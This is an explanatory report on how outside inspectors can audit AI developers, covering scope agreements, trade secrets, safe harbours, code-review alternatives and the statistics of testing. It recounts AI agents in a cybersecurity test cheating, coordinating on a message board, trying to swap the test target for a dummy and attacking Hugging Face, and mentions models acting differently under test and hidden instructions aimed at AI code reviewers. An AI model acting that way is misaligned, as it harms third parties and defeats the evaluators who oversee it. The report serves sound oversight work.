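The word "selected" helps OpenAI because it sets no minimum. The company could choose two models and a few checkpoints of each and still claim to have kept its word. The list also leaves open who makes the selection, which parts of training it must cover and what Apollo will receive in the second stage. Outsiders cannot tell from the published terms whether OpenAI has broken an agreement or the two sides understood it differently from the start.

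METR's first assessment also covers only part of one model's training, so an inspection with a narrow scope can still be useful. METR's question fits the training run it was promised access to, while Apollo also has to judge claims about testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an inspection around claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. If the parties had also written down the minimum evidence each claim required, they would probably have discovered their disagreement before announcing the project.

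### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR had examined OpenAI's systems under quite different terms a few months earlier. The Hugging Face attack arose from a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat. The agents set up a message board on 8 July, began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July and wound down on 12 July, after many of their runs had ended.

METR (2026) investigated seven specific questions about the incident and called its answers preliminary. It reconstructed the order of the agents' main actions and explained how they worked together on the message board, for instance in an attempt to replace the target of the test with a dummy. It could hardly have done this without detailed records of the agents' actions and messages to one another.

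METR published its report in August, so the investigation lasted seven weeks at most, and it covered only one event. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had removed some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property, so readers know that some figures are missing.

A scope is easier to write for an incident than for Apollo's assessment. The attack had dates, a known set of agents and a victim, and the company could identify many of the relevant records before the inspectors began. Apollo has to look for something that may never have happened. A single hidden attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that models have made none, but a thousand harmless transcripts would only make the claim more likely, to a degree that depends on how OpenAI chose them.

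METR was explaining an attack that was already public, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in a credible account of it. Apollo might find a problem that nobody outside the company has heard of. Because of this difference, the comparison does not show that OpenAI was more open in August than in December.

### Anthropic's pledge

Altman's promise followed one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Amodei offered outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. The evaluators could also publish what access they were given or refused. Krywko reports that Amodei promised access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have.

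Unlike a list, a comparison with particular employees covers records that the inspectors did not know to ask for. It is also more exact than "employee-like", since a salesperson and a senior researcher see very different things. But an outsider cannot easily check what a risk team sees, so the contract could name a few of its members, give the inspectors the same computer permissions, and put any exceptions in writing.

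Even with Amodei's pledge, Anthropic and its evaluators still have to agree on a scope clause that sets the models, the questions and the length of each inspection. The word "comparable" could cause the same trouble as "selected".

### Why developers want some discretion

Developers have good reasons not to promise everything in advance. Security is the most serious reason, because every additional account gives a thief another way in, and a powerful model can do damage if testers fail to isolate it. After incidents during outside cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with testers, as well as requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

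These concerns justify conditions on how inspectors work, such as company laptops and supervised rooms. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could use such a power to reject known critics, so it helps that the agreement names the grounds. Security is a weaker reason to drop a question if inspectors could answer it on the developer's own machines.

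Inspections also take up employees' time. If each of Apollo's six evaluators interviewed someone for two hours a week, they would use about 200 hours of staff time in four months. A large company can spare that, but the few engineers who understand a particular training run may be the ones it needs most before a release. The parties could agree on a weekly limit and let the inspectors decide how to use it.

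During an inspection, a developer may also abandon the model named in the contract, and nobody gains if the inspectors must spend another two months on it. The contract could let the developer propose a substitute on two conditions: the inspectors must agree that studying it would answer the same questions, and the company must keep the old model's records. Flexibility can help inspectors too, and Transluce's right to request more access may be an example.

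Chen's objection to Meinke's post also raises the concern that developers will be reluctant to make provisional offers if inspectors may publish them the next day. But publicity may be the only pressure an inspector can apply when the company controls the files. A one-week wait before either side goes public would give the developer time to correct a misunderstanding but not to stall for long.

### What an inspector can do when access narrows

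Publishing the scope before work starts helps most, because outsiders can then compare it with the final report. Transluce did much of this when it announced its access, its length of stay and the conditions on its staff. The parties can keep security-sensitive details in a private annex and publish a general description of them. If they change the scope later, they should publish the change with its date and reason.

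Inspectors should also log their requests, as Transluce will need to do for its promised account of what OpenAI approved and declined. The log should include dates, because a company can in effect refuse a request by delaying it. If Transluce asked for transcripts in its first week and received them in its sixth, it would have no time to study them, but a list without dates would show the request as approved.

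A log cannot produce the missing evidence, so the parties also need someone to settle disputes. The board committee that hears Transluce's disagreements is separate from OpenAI's management but still part of its governance. An arbitrator whom both sides choose would be more neutral, though the developer would have to trust that person with its secrets.

Whoever decides a dispute has to do so quickly, because ten days of argument would take up almost a quarter of Transluce's six weeks. The contract could give the arbiter five working days to decide and extend the inspection by the length of the dispute. Otherwise, a developer could use up the inspection time by raising disputes, even if it lost all of them.

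If the inspector does not get the evidence she needs, she can limit her conclusions to what she was able to assess. Apollo's reports are to include the questions it could not assess, so it might report on training incentives and mark the claim about internal use "not assessed". This is usually better than leaving, because the public still learns something. But the report has to state what is missing beside the main finding, since a reader who sees "no evidence of subversion" on the first page may never reach a list of limitations on page 40.

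The inspector should be able to withdraw as a last resort, with the right to announce the withdrawal and give the reason in general terms. The developer should then stop citing the inspection as support for its safety claims. In METR's earlier exercise with four AI companies, the companies could leave silently. The public would get no warning if an inspector also had to leave silently.

Even with this right, an inspector may hesitate to use it, since she will have spent months preparing and may hope to return. The decision would be easier if the contract set the threshold for ending the inspection. For example, Apollo and OpenAI could have agreed that if Apollo lacked the minimum evidence for two of the four claims by the end of the second month, it would end the assessment and explain why.

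## How can intellectual property be protected without emptying the inspection?

Even a developer that has agreed to a broad scope may refuse a request by saying the material is its intellectual property. People use that phrase for several kinds of information, some of which are not intellectual property. An inspector who doesn't ask which kind the developer means may lose evidence that she could have examined safely.

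### What the phrase covers

| Information | Why a developer might withhold it | What an inspection could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as source code, parameters and training methods | Competitors could use them. | The company's lead over its rivals, which it may never recover after a leak |
| Copyright works, such as software and the books in the training data | The owner controls who may copy them. | Very little if the inspector only reads them, though publishing long extracts could infringe the copyright |
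| Patents | The holder controls who may use the invention. | Almost nothing once the patent is public, but revealing an invention too early could prevent the company from patenting it |
| Personal data | Privacy law protects the people concerned. | Those people's privacy |
| Security-sensitive details, such as wording that defeats a model's filters | Attackers could use them. | The safety of the public and of the company's systems |

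The last two are not intellectual property. Among the others, trade secrets are most at risk, but they can leak in different ways. The parameters of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a thief has to copy them, which a locked computer prevents. It doesn't protect a training method, which may fit into one sentence that an inspector could remember.

Copyright is a weak reason to hide training data from an inspector who only wants to look at it. The developer's real worry may be that the inspector will find books it had no permission to copy, but that legal risk doesn't justify narrowing the inspection. For patents, a short check before publication, such as the 30 days in the pymetrics contract, is enough.

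FAIRiCUBE, a European research project that applies AI to environmental data, could protect people's privacy while keeping its code open. Jetschny (2024) reports in *OEI* that the project put its source code under the MIT licence, so anyone can inspect it. But the licences for some Dutch farmland and wildlife data required the project to blur locations to at least 100 metres, so that nobody could recognise individuals.

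The contract should therefore require the developer to name the category of any information it withholds. If the information is personal data, the inspector can ask for totals or anonymised records. If it is a phrase that defeats a filter, she can study it and leave it out of her report.

### What the law treats as a trade secret

In the European Union, the main rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Information has to meet three conditions to qualify:

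1. Specialists in the field do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

A training method that the company has described in a published paper fails the first condition. Bad test results are harder to classify. Suppose an internal test shows that a model gives dangerous medical advice in 8% of cases. A rival could not build anything with that number, but the company would lose customers if it were released. Under the Directive's preamble, information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, so the company's lawyers could claim the 8% as a trade secret. The inspector could reply that the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality. The parties can avoid this argument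 by agreeing in advance that results about the system's behaviour are not confidential.

The Directive leaves more room for inspection than developers sometimes suggest. It allows people to learn a secret by studying or testing a publicly available product, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. It also allows them to acquire a secret where other laws require or permit it, and the preamble gives statutory audits as an example. The auditor may still have a duty to keep the secret.

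There are also public-interest exceptions. A court must dismiss a company's claim if the person revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Another exception covers freedom of expression, including freedom of the press.

People disagreed from the start about how much protection this gives. The German industry and employers' federations complained in *Trade secrets* (BDI/BDA, February 2016) that the exception for informants was too strong. Martin Jefflén, president of the European managers' union Eurocadres, thought it was too weak. According to the European Federation of Journalists, he believed that a term as general as "general public interest" created a high risk of ending up in court.

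Jefflén's concern matters more to an inspector, who can use the exception only after the company has sued her. Even then, if a model is dangerous but nobody has broken a law or behaved badly, she may struggle to show "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". Her contract should therefore give her an explicit right to report serious dangers to a regulator.

### What a non-disclosure agreement can and cannot do

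A non-disclosure agreement is the usual protection for secrets that an inspector can remember. Under the Directive, it is unlawful to reveal a trade secret in breach of such an agreement or to use it for a purpose the contract forbids. An inspector who learned an efficient training method could not sell it to a rival or apply it in her own start-up.

But the agreement can't make anyone forget a secret, and a lawsuit may not repair the damage. A nonprofit with $500,000 in the bank could not compensate a developer for a lost advantage worth $1 billion. Fear of a lawsuit can also lead an honest inspector to drop a finding because she isn't sure she may publish it.

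The worst confidentiality agreements cover "all information received during the inspection". Almost every finding rests on such information, so the developer could treat the whole report as confidential. A better agreement lists the protected items, such as the training code and parameters of two named models, and states that the inspector's conclusions are not among them. It should also exempt anything that she already knew, that is already public or that she later works out independently.

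The contract should also specify when the duty of confidentiality ends. Under the Directive, a court-ordered duty to keep a trade secret lapses once specialists generally know the information. A contract can copy this rule. It suits AI because a valuable training method may be common knowledge two years later.

An inspector who has visited several developers will have a good idea of which training methods encourage deception, and she can't easily separate that general skill from what each company told her. The Directive leaves employees free to use the experience and skills they honestly acquired at work. An inspector's contract should give her the same freedom, or she may be unable to accept her next job.

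### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

Uninvited researchers don't sign a non-disclosure agreement, but they usually have to create an account and accept the company's terms of service, which may forbid the tests they want to run. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the company's monitors may not be able to tell her from a criminal.

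Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into the most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Out of fear, some researchers chose milder topics or shared their results only with close contacts. This last point comes from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues, which don't show how common the fear is.

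"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts. Trusted universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends. Researchers need both protections, because a company that promised not to sue could still stop their testing by suspending their accounts.

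OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Meta and Anthropic, however, kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith and protected only traditional security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection.

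American copyright law bans people from getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers also asked for an exemption from this ban to study biased and other harmful outputs of generative AI. In October 2024 the head of the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not solve. The Librarian of Congress agreed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the decision as partly favorable, because the office had in effect confirmed that common research techniques do not break that law.

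The next round of exemptions is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the first comments. However, even a broad exemption would not restore a suspended account.

Companies can protect researchers without waiting for a change in the law. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised. As CyberScoop reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, they also promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if somebody else does. The framework is voluntary, so it protects only people who test the products of companies that adopt it.

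CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do no more than is necessary to prove a flaw and to notify the company before they reveal it. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

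Terms of service give trade secrets only limited protection, because the researcher sees what any customer could see. The main exception is when someone collects millions of answers to train an imitation of the model. A safe harbour could exclude such collection and still protect a researcher who asks a few thousand questions about weapons or race.

### Letting inspectors look without letting them copy

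Invited inspectors see material that customers never do, so their access needs stronger safeguards. Developers can borrow one from software lawsuits, where each side's experts may have to read the other's source code. The owner puts the code on a computer without an internet connection, in a room where the experts can search it and take notes but not copy files. Somebody may watch the experts and check their notes for long extracts of code.

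The inspection depends heavily on how well the room is equipped. Paul Martin of Harbor Labs, which reviews code for litigation, writes that opposing lawyers often supply poor equipment, such as a single laptop with a small screen. An AI inspector also needs enough computing power to run the model, because she will learn almost nothing from reading its billions of parameters. The contract should specify the hardware, the software and the opening hours.

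A supervised machine worked reasonably well for the pymetrics audit. But whoever runs the machine can see what the inspectors search for and may guess what they suspect. A neutral company could run it instead, or the developer could let its security staff, but not the engineers under inspection, read the activity records.

The developer can show a secret only to a cleared team of two or three inspectors, who examine it and give their colleagues only their conclusions. Courts can similarly restrict documents and hearings to a few people under the Trade Secrets Directive, but the group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The court can then give everyone else a version of its judgment with the secrets removed.

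With so few people given access, a mistake may go unnoticed, because the cleared inspectors can't show a puzzling piece of code to a specialist outside the team and readers can't check their reasoning. It would help if two inspectors wrote down their conclusions separately before comparing them. The developer should also preserve the evidence so that another cleared person can examine it later.

**Queries on the developer's computers.** Here the inspector sends her analysis to the data, and only the results come back. Suppose she wants to compare how a hiring tool treats men and women:

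1. The developer gives her invented records with the same format as the real ones.
2. She writes a program that calculates each group's pass rate and tests it on the invented records.
3. The developer checks that the program does not copy anything it shouldn't, and runs it on the real records.
4. She receives two numbers, perhaps 50% for men and 38% for women.

The ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule, and she has not seen a single applicant's file.

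Results can still leak secrets if the inspector asks enough questions. If 100 applicants have an average score of 62, and the average without one of them is 62.2, then that applicant scored 42.2. The developer can refuse questions about small groups, limit the number of queries or add small random errors to the answers. All of these also make it harder to find discrimination against a small minority.

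The inspector also has to trust that the developer ran her program on the right records, much as the experts in Copenhagen had to trust the emergency service's labels.

**Cryptographic fingerprints.** An inspector may test one model while customers use another. A hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, can help detect this. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one parameter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same string.

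The inspector computes the fingerprint of the model file she tests and puts it in her report. If the fingerprint of the file on the company's servers matches, the two files are identical. Nobody has to reveal the parameters to make the comparison.

A dishonest company could report the right fingerprint while its servers run something else. To guard against this, the inspector could make unannounced checks, or the company could use chips that sign a record of the software they load, though the inspector would then have to trust the chips. The match also fails after every update, even a harmless one. Filters and standing instructions need their own fingerprints.

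Watching an employee release a model, as the pymetrics team did, gives good evidence about the process on that day, but it can't show that the company will use the same code a month later.

**Automated code review.** An AI system could read all the developer's code and report only what is relevant to the inspector's question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests this as one of 28 ways to check whether companies are obeying an international ban on certain AI research. The system could also read experiment records and internal documents. Human inspectors would learn that a piece of code broke the rules, but not the proprietary details.

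The same method could serve an ordinary inspection. To check whether training rewarded deception, for example, the reviewer could search millions of lines and report three suspicious scoring rules. Companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, but Scher warns that some of his 28 proposals are not yet ready for use.

He identifies two difficulties with this one. Inspectors have to make sure that the right review takes place every time, and they need a reviewer that is competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. For instance, an engineer could hide an instruction in the code telling the reviewer to ignore a file.

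The inspector could plant 20 known faults in a copy of the code and count how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 17, she knows it misses some faults, and it may miss a larger share of real ones if they are harder to spot than those she planted. She should also be able to read the code around each fault it reports, because otherwise she can't tell which reports are false.

A developer can combine these methods in one inspection. Queries suit customer records, and supervised machines suit parameters. A small team under a narrow non-disclosure agreement is probably the best available protection for training methods that someone could memorise.

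### Who owns the tests and the findings?

Inspectors also have intellectual property to protect. A good set of test questions can take months to write and loses much of its value once the developer sees it.

Suppose an inspector has 500 questions designed to elicit medical advice no doctor would give, and the model answers 60% of them safely. If the developer trains the model on those questions, it may answer 98% of them safely the next time, but might answer only 65% of new questions on the same subject safely. The second report would then greatly exaggerate the improvement, because the model would mostly have learned how to answer the inspector's particular questions.

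This can happen without intent to cheat. The inspector has to send her questions to the model, and the company may store them with millions of other conversations that it later uses for training. The contract should forbid the company from training on her questions and require it to delete them after an agreed time. Inspectors who work on the developer's own devices, as Transluce does, probably have more trouble keeping their tests private.

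The developer also has a fair claim to see some of the questions, because its engineers can't fix a fault they know nothing about. The inspector could hand over 100 of the 500, chosen to show every type of failure, and keep the other 400 for a second test. She could also publish a fingerprint of the full set before the first test. If the developer later accused her of changing the questions to get a worse result, she could show the originals to an arbitrator, who would check them against the fingerprint.

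An evaluation company may keep its test questions secret so that it can sell them again, but then outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good. Publishing a sample of the questions and a full description of the scoring would help, and the inspector could release the whole set once she stops using it.

Copyright in the questions, the software and the report normally belongs to the inspector or her employer, but a contract can transfer it. Companies often use a standard clause that gives the client everything a contractor produces, which would make the developer the owner of the test it had to pass. The inspector should keep her tests, her report and the right to use her methods elsewhere, and give the developer permission to use the findings for repairs. The contract needs separate terms for when she may publish and what she must redact, because ownership doesn't settle either question.

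### What drug factories show

Government inspectors routinely see drug companies' valuable secrets. The European Commission's *Conduct of inspections of pharmaceutical manufacturers or importers* (2024) sets out the rules for these visits. Authorities may inspect a factory at any time, including during night shifts. Their inspectors examine manufacturing formulas, processing instructions and batch records, and may take samples and copies of documents. The guidance states that they will see confidential information and should handle it "with integrity and great care".

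The Commission does shield the reports of a company's inspections of itself. Inspectors check that the company has a system for these inspections, but they normally do not read the reports. The guidance gives no reason, but the rule presumably encourages staff to write down problems candidly. AI inspectors could not adopt the rule in full, because a developer's internal tests may be the best evidence of dangerous behaviour, and Transluce's whole task is to judge such tests.

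Other industries with sensitive technology also admit inspectors. Scher notes that the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no country has yet used that power.

A developer could reply that AI parameters are much easier to steal than a drug. Someone who steals a drug formula still needs a factory, ingredients and permission to sell the product, while someone who steals a model's parameters has an exact copy of the product and can run it on rented computers the same day. If the model can help with cyberattacks, the theft may also endanger people with no connection to the company.

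This is a good reason to be stricter about copying than drug inspectors are. But an inspector rarely needs her own copy of the parameters, since she can run the model on the developer's machines. Training methods are much like manufacturing processes, which drug inspectors already study in detail.

The greater difference may be who inspects. Drug inspectors are public officials with legal powers and no competing clients, while an AI inspector may work for a small nonprofit that also inspects the developer's rivals and has few people to protect its computers. The developer can reasonably refuse to send its model's parameters to such a nonprofit, but it has much less reason to stop the same inspectors from testing the model at the developer's premises.

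## What can an inspection establish when code review is not permitted?

A developer may refuse to let inspectors read its code, even under strict safeguards. In his slides on Z-Inspection, Zicari (2024) lists source code analysis as only one source of evidence, alongside a system's design, its development process, testing, experience in the field and published trials. He does not say there when an owner should permit a code review. Vetter and colleagues leave that decision to the intellectual property talks during set-up.

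Google's *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper addressed mainly to governments, describes code reviews as a possibility "at the extreme", provided the reviewers have enough expertise and the review poses no risk to the system's security, the privacy of the underlying data or intellectual property.

Read literally, these conditions would let a developer refuse almost any request, because every outsider who reads the code adds some risk. Google has an interest in a strict test because it builds AI systems that outsiders might want to inspect. It would be fairer to weigh what the review would reveal against the risk that remains after precautions such as a locked room and a small cleared team. The condition about expertise is sounder, since even the Z-Inspection teams had too few people who could review code.

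When a developer cannot explain its system well enough, for technical or commercial reasons, Google recommends combining other methods. Users can report faults and contest results, testers can try to break the system, and auditors can check its documents or outputs. Reports and appeals also leave records that an inspector can use. If 400 people appealed benefits decisions and staff reversed 120 of them, the system makes mistakes. But an inspector can infer little from that 30% about people who never appealed, because people who appealed probably had stronger cases.

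Z-Inspection deals with missing evidence by separating each claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose a vendor claims that its hiring tool ignores an applicant's sex. The evidence might be that the score stays the same when the inspector changes "Emma" to "James". The argument is that a tool that used sex would have changed the score. Once the inspector writes this argument down, she can see that it is weak, because the tool might infer sex from details she left unchanged, such as a women's college or a career break. She can test those details too, or record the claim as an assumption.

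### What the code would have shown

Suppose a pharmacy chain commissions an inspection of a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and the vendor refuses to show its code. If the chatbot were an ordinary program, the inspector would lose a great deal, because reading the code might have revealed, for example, that somebody had entered the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 40 grams instead of 4.

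What the chatbot has learned about paracetamol is stored in its parameters, not in a line of source code. The source code would show how the vendor trained it. The inspector could check whether the training programs removed customers' names, whether the scoring rules rewarded quick answers over careful ones, and whether the vendor kept its test questions out of the training data. She could also read the rules around the model, such as one that blocks questions about overdoses or one that sets when a pharmacist takes over.

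Without code review, an inspector therefore has the most difficulty checking claims about how the vendor built the system. If the vendor says that it never trained the chatbot on customers' private conversations, test questions cannot prove the claim, though a single question could disprove it if the chatbot recited a real conversation in reply. Claims about the quality of the answers are less affected, because the inspector would have to test the answers even if she had read all the code.

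She also loses a way to explain failures. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about one drug, she can report the fault, but she must rely on the vendor to find the cause. She may also be unable to tell whether the vendor has fixed the fault or only blocked her question.

### What other evidence can support

Each kind of evidence suits different claims about the chatbot.

| Evidence | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
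|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | The chatbot rarely recommends a dangerous dose in answer to ordinary questions. | Why it fails when it does, and how it answers unusual questions |
| Documents and interviews | The vendor has a procedure for handling complaints, and its staff know about it. | Whether the chatbot's answers are any good |
| The vendor's own test results | The vendor tested this version for dangerous advice before release. | Whether it left out tests with bad results |
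| Published trials | Customers in the trial made fewer mistakes with their medicines when they used the chatbot. | Whether other customers, or users of a later version, would benefit too |
| Observation in use | Pharmacists check the answers that the software flags as risky. | What they do when nobody is watching, and which errors nobody notices |

Mökander divides AI audits into technology-oriented ones, which examine what a system does, and process-oriented ones, which examine how its provider manages quality. He argues that a good audit needs both. An inspector who cannot review the code has even more reason to combine them, because a test may expose a fault that the documents omit, and an interview may show which tests to run.

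### No failures in 3,000 tests

An inspection that finds no failures does not show that a system never fails, though readers easily take it that way. Suppose an inspector tests a chatbot on 3,000 questions drawn independently and at random from those that customers ask, and it never recommends a dangerous dose. It could still recommend one to a customer later.

If the chatbot fails on a proportion *p* of such questions, the chance that it answers all 3,000 without failing is (1 − *p*)^3,000. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if the true rate were 0.1% or more, a test of this size would reveal at least one failure at least about 95% of the time. When the test finds no failures, statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large test without a failure, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

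If customers ask a million questions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but this test cannot rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one dangerous answer a day, the inspector would need to ask 3 million questions without a failure. A single failure among her 3,000 questions would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or nearly 1,600 dangerous answers a day.

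Even these figures assume a well-designed test:

- The questions must be independent. If the inspector wrote 100 questions and reworded each of them 30 times, and the chatbot treats all the versions alike, she has in effect asked only 100. The bound is then about 3%.
- The people or software scoring the answers must recognise a failure. If they miss half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
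- The questions must resemble those that customers ask. If only 60 of the 3,000 were in Polish, the bound for questions in Polish is about 5%.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it from how it behaves in ordinary use.

The calculation covers only ordinary customers. An attacker who wants instructions for poisoning somebody can reword the request until the chatbot complies. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a program that made 10,000 independent attempts would succeed about ten times. To assess misuse, an inspector has to search for failures as persistently as an attacker would.

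### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that an inspector can search for failures much more effectively with access to the model's internals. Instead of guessing, she can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and follow those that push the model towards a failure. She can also study the model's internal activity for signs of what it has learned.

Another method is fine-tuning, in which the inspector trains a copy of the model a little further. If the chatbot refuses 3,000 requests for information about poisons, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have learned not to share it. The refusals look the same in both cases, but if a little extra training makes the copy answer correctly, the model probably had the knowledge already. This matters if a thief could steal the model or customers can retrain it, because either could remove the refusals.

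Casper and colleagues also want inspectors to have access to documentation, which helps them design better tests. They want inspectors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because readers cannot interpret the results otherwise.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box tests. An inspector can try situations that have not yet arisen, easily question an AI system repeatedly, and use the same method whatever the system's inner workings. For example, a regulator could put the same 3,000 questions to five vendors' chatbots and compare the answers, even if the vendors had built them completely differently. Black-box access also avoids some risks of stronger access, presumably including the theft of parameters.

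The paper goes too far in describing black-box audit results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That could be true only if the inspector tested the version customers use, with the same instructions and filters, on the kinds of questions they ask. A vendor that gives her a special test account may have changed the version, the instructions or the filters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an inspector needs more than black-box access. The answer seems to depend on the claim being tested. Outside tests can often disprove a claim. For example, a test with 94 volunteers showed that the hiring tools Humantic AI and Crystal scored the same people inconsistently. Outside tests can also show roughly how often a system fails on ordinary inputs, but they cannot establish that no input will make it fail, that it lacks a dangerous ability,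 or that the developer trained it in a particular way.

Cases from 2026 mostly support Casper and colleagues, though the extra evidence came from records of what the models wrote and did. Apollo Research could read some of the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra, which gave it reason to doubt the model's good results, and METR needed the agents' messages to explain the Hugging Face attack. An inspector who cannot see the source code should therefore ask for such records, which a developer may be more willing to show than the code.

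Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products that anyone could use.

### Documents and interviews: the AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, underwent a process-oriented audit in the last quarter of 2021. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe how the company prepared for the audit and what happened. They observed the company for 12 months, joined its meetings with the auditors and interviewed 18 people.

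In November 2020, the company's board published ethical principles for data and AI, including that AI systems must be fair, secure and explainable. An outside firm then audited how far the company had put these principles into practice. It examined the company's overall rules and procedures, and studied selected projects in more depth. The auditors interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, but did not review source code, data sets or model outputs in detail. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a working year for one person.

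One participant was surprised that the auditors asked only about basic assumptions and whether the documentation was complete: "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The doubt was reasonable, because auditors who ask only these questions could find that every project had a written fairness assessment and a named person in charge, and still not notice that a model gave poor results for older patients.

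Yet the same participant also showed what interviews can reveal. When a meeting turned to the data behind one of the company's AI systems, this person admitted not knowing the answer. An outside partner held the data, and the participant had tried and failed to get it. AstraZeneca had promised to use robust and inclusive data sets, but it could not check whether it had kept that promise for this system. A review of the company's own code might well have missed the problem, because the partner held the evidence.

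The auditors asked open questions and followed up on the answers. One of them considered this far more informative than using a prepared list. Open questions are also harder for staff to rehearse. A manager who knows little about the tests can tick "yes" beside "Do you test for bias?" but will struggle to explain which groups the team compared and what it did about the differences.

The selection of projects was a more serious weakness than the lack of code review. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for the detailed reviews. A department could have put forward its best work, so even a thorough examination of those projects would not have justified a conclusion about the others. An inspector could ask for a list of every AI project above a certain budget and choose from it at random. If the company cannot produce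 the list, the inspector should report that as a finding.

Mökander and Floridi defend process audits because such audits require less proprietary information and can improve a company's future systems. They accept that a process audit can verify claims about how a company manages quality, but not claims about the effects self-learning systems may have over time. Their study cannot show that the audit improved any AI system, because they observed the company's difficulties but did not measure how its models behaved.

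AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research, as the article discloses. The audit was for the company's own decision-makers, who, unlike members of the public, could follow up on a vague answer by asking a colleague.

### The developer's tests, published trials and observation

A developer has usually run far more tests than an inspector has time for, so its results can be valuable even if she cannot see the code. However, the developer may report them selectively. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The inspector should ask for a list of every test the developer ran on the version in question, including any it abandoned, and then repeat some of them herself.

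Suppose a developer reports 40 test results and four are wrong. If the inspector repeats eight of the tests, chosen at random, she has about a 61% chance of including at least one of the wrong results. Eight is one in five, the same proportion that the engineers repeated in Gujarat. If she repeats 15, the chance rises to 86%. She needs the developer's questions and scoring rules, because otherwise she cannot tell a false result from a difference in method. Repeating tests also cannot reveal a result that the developer left off the list.

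Published trials can measure how an AI system affects people. The Copenhagen trial showed that the alerts had not significantly helped dispatchers, which no one could have learned from the system's proprietary code. But a trial tests one version of a system in one place. If the pharmacy's vendor has retrained its chatbot since the trial, the results are good evidence only about the older version. The inspector should also ask whether the vendor ran other trials that it did not publish.

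Watching people use the system can expose problems outside the software. Mökander notes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than from failed technical components. Suppose the vendor claims that a pharmacist reviews every answer the software flags as risky, and the inspector watches a pharmacist approve 200 answers in 20 minutes, or one every six seconds. The claim is true, but the review offers customers little protection. Staff may also take more care while the inspector is in the room, so she should compare what she sees with the system's records from ordinary days.

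Records of actual use can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. Inspectors can also use them to answer questions that a code review leaves open, as in the later analysis of pymetrics' real applicants.

Complaints are a weaker guide, because people report only the failures they notice. A customer may complain if the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but someone who takes slightly too much medicine on its advice may never connect the advice with feeling ill. The inspector could have pharmacists check a random sample of past answers.

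### Matching the conclusion to the access

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The level describes the audit, not the system, so a model could do well in an AAL-1 audit and badly in an AAL-2 audit.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
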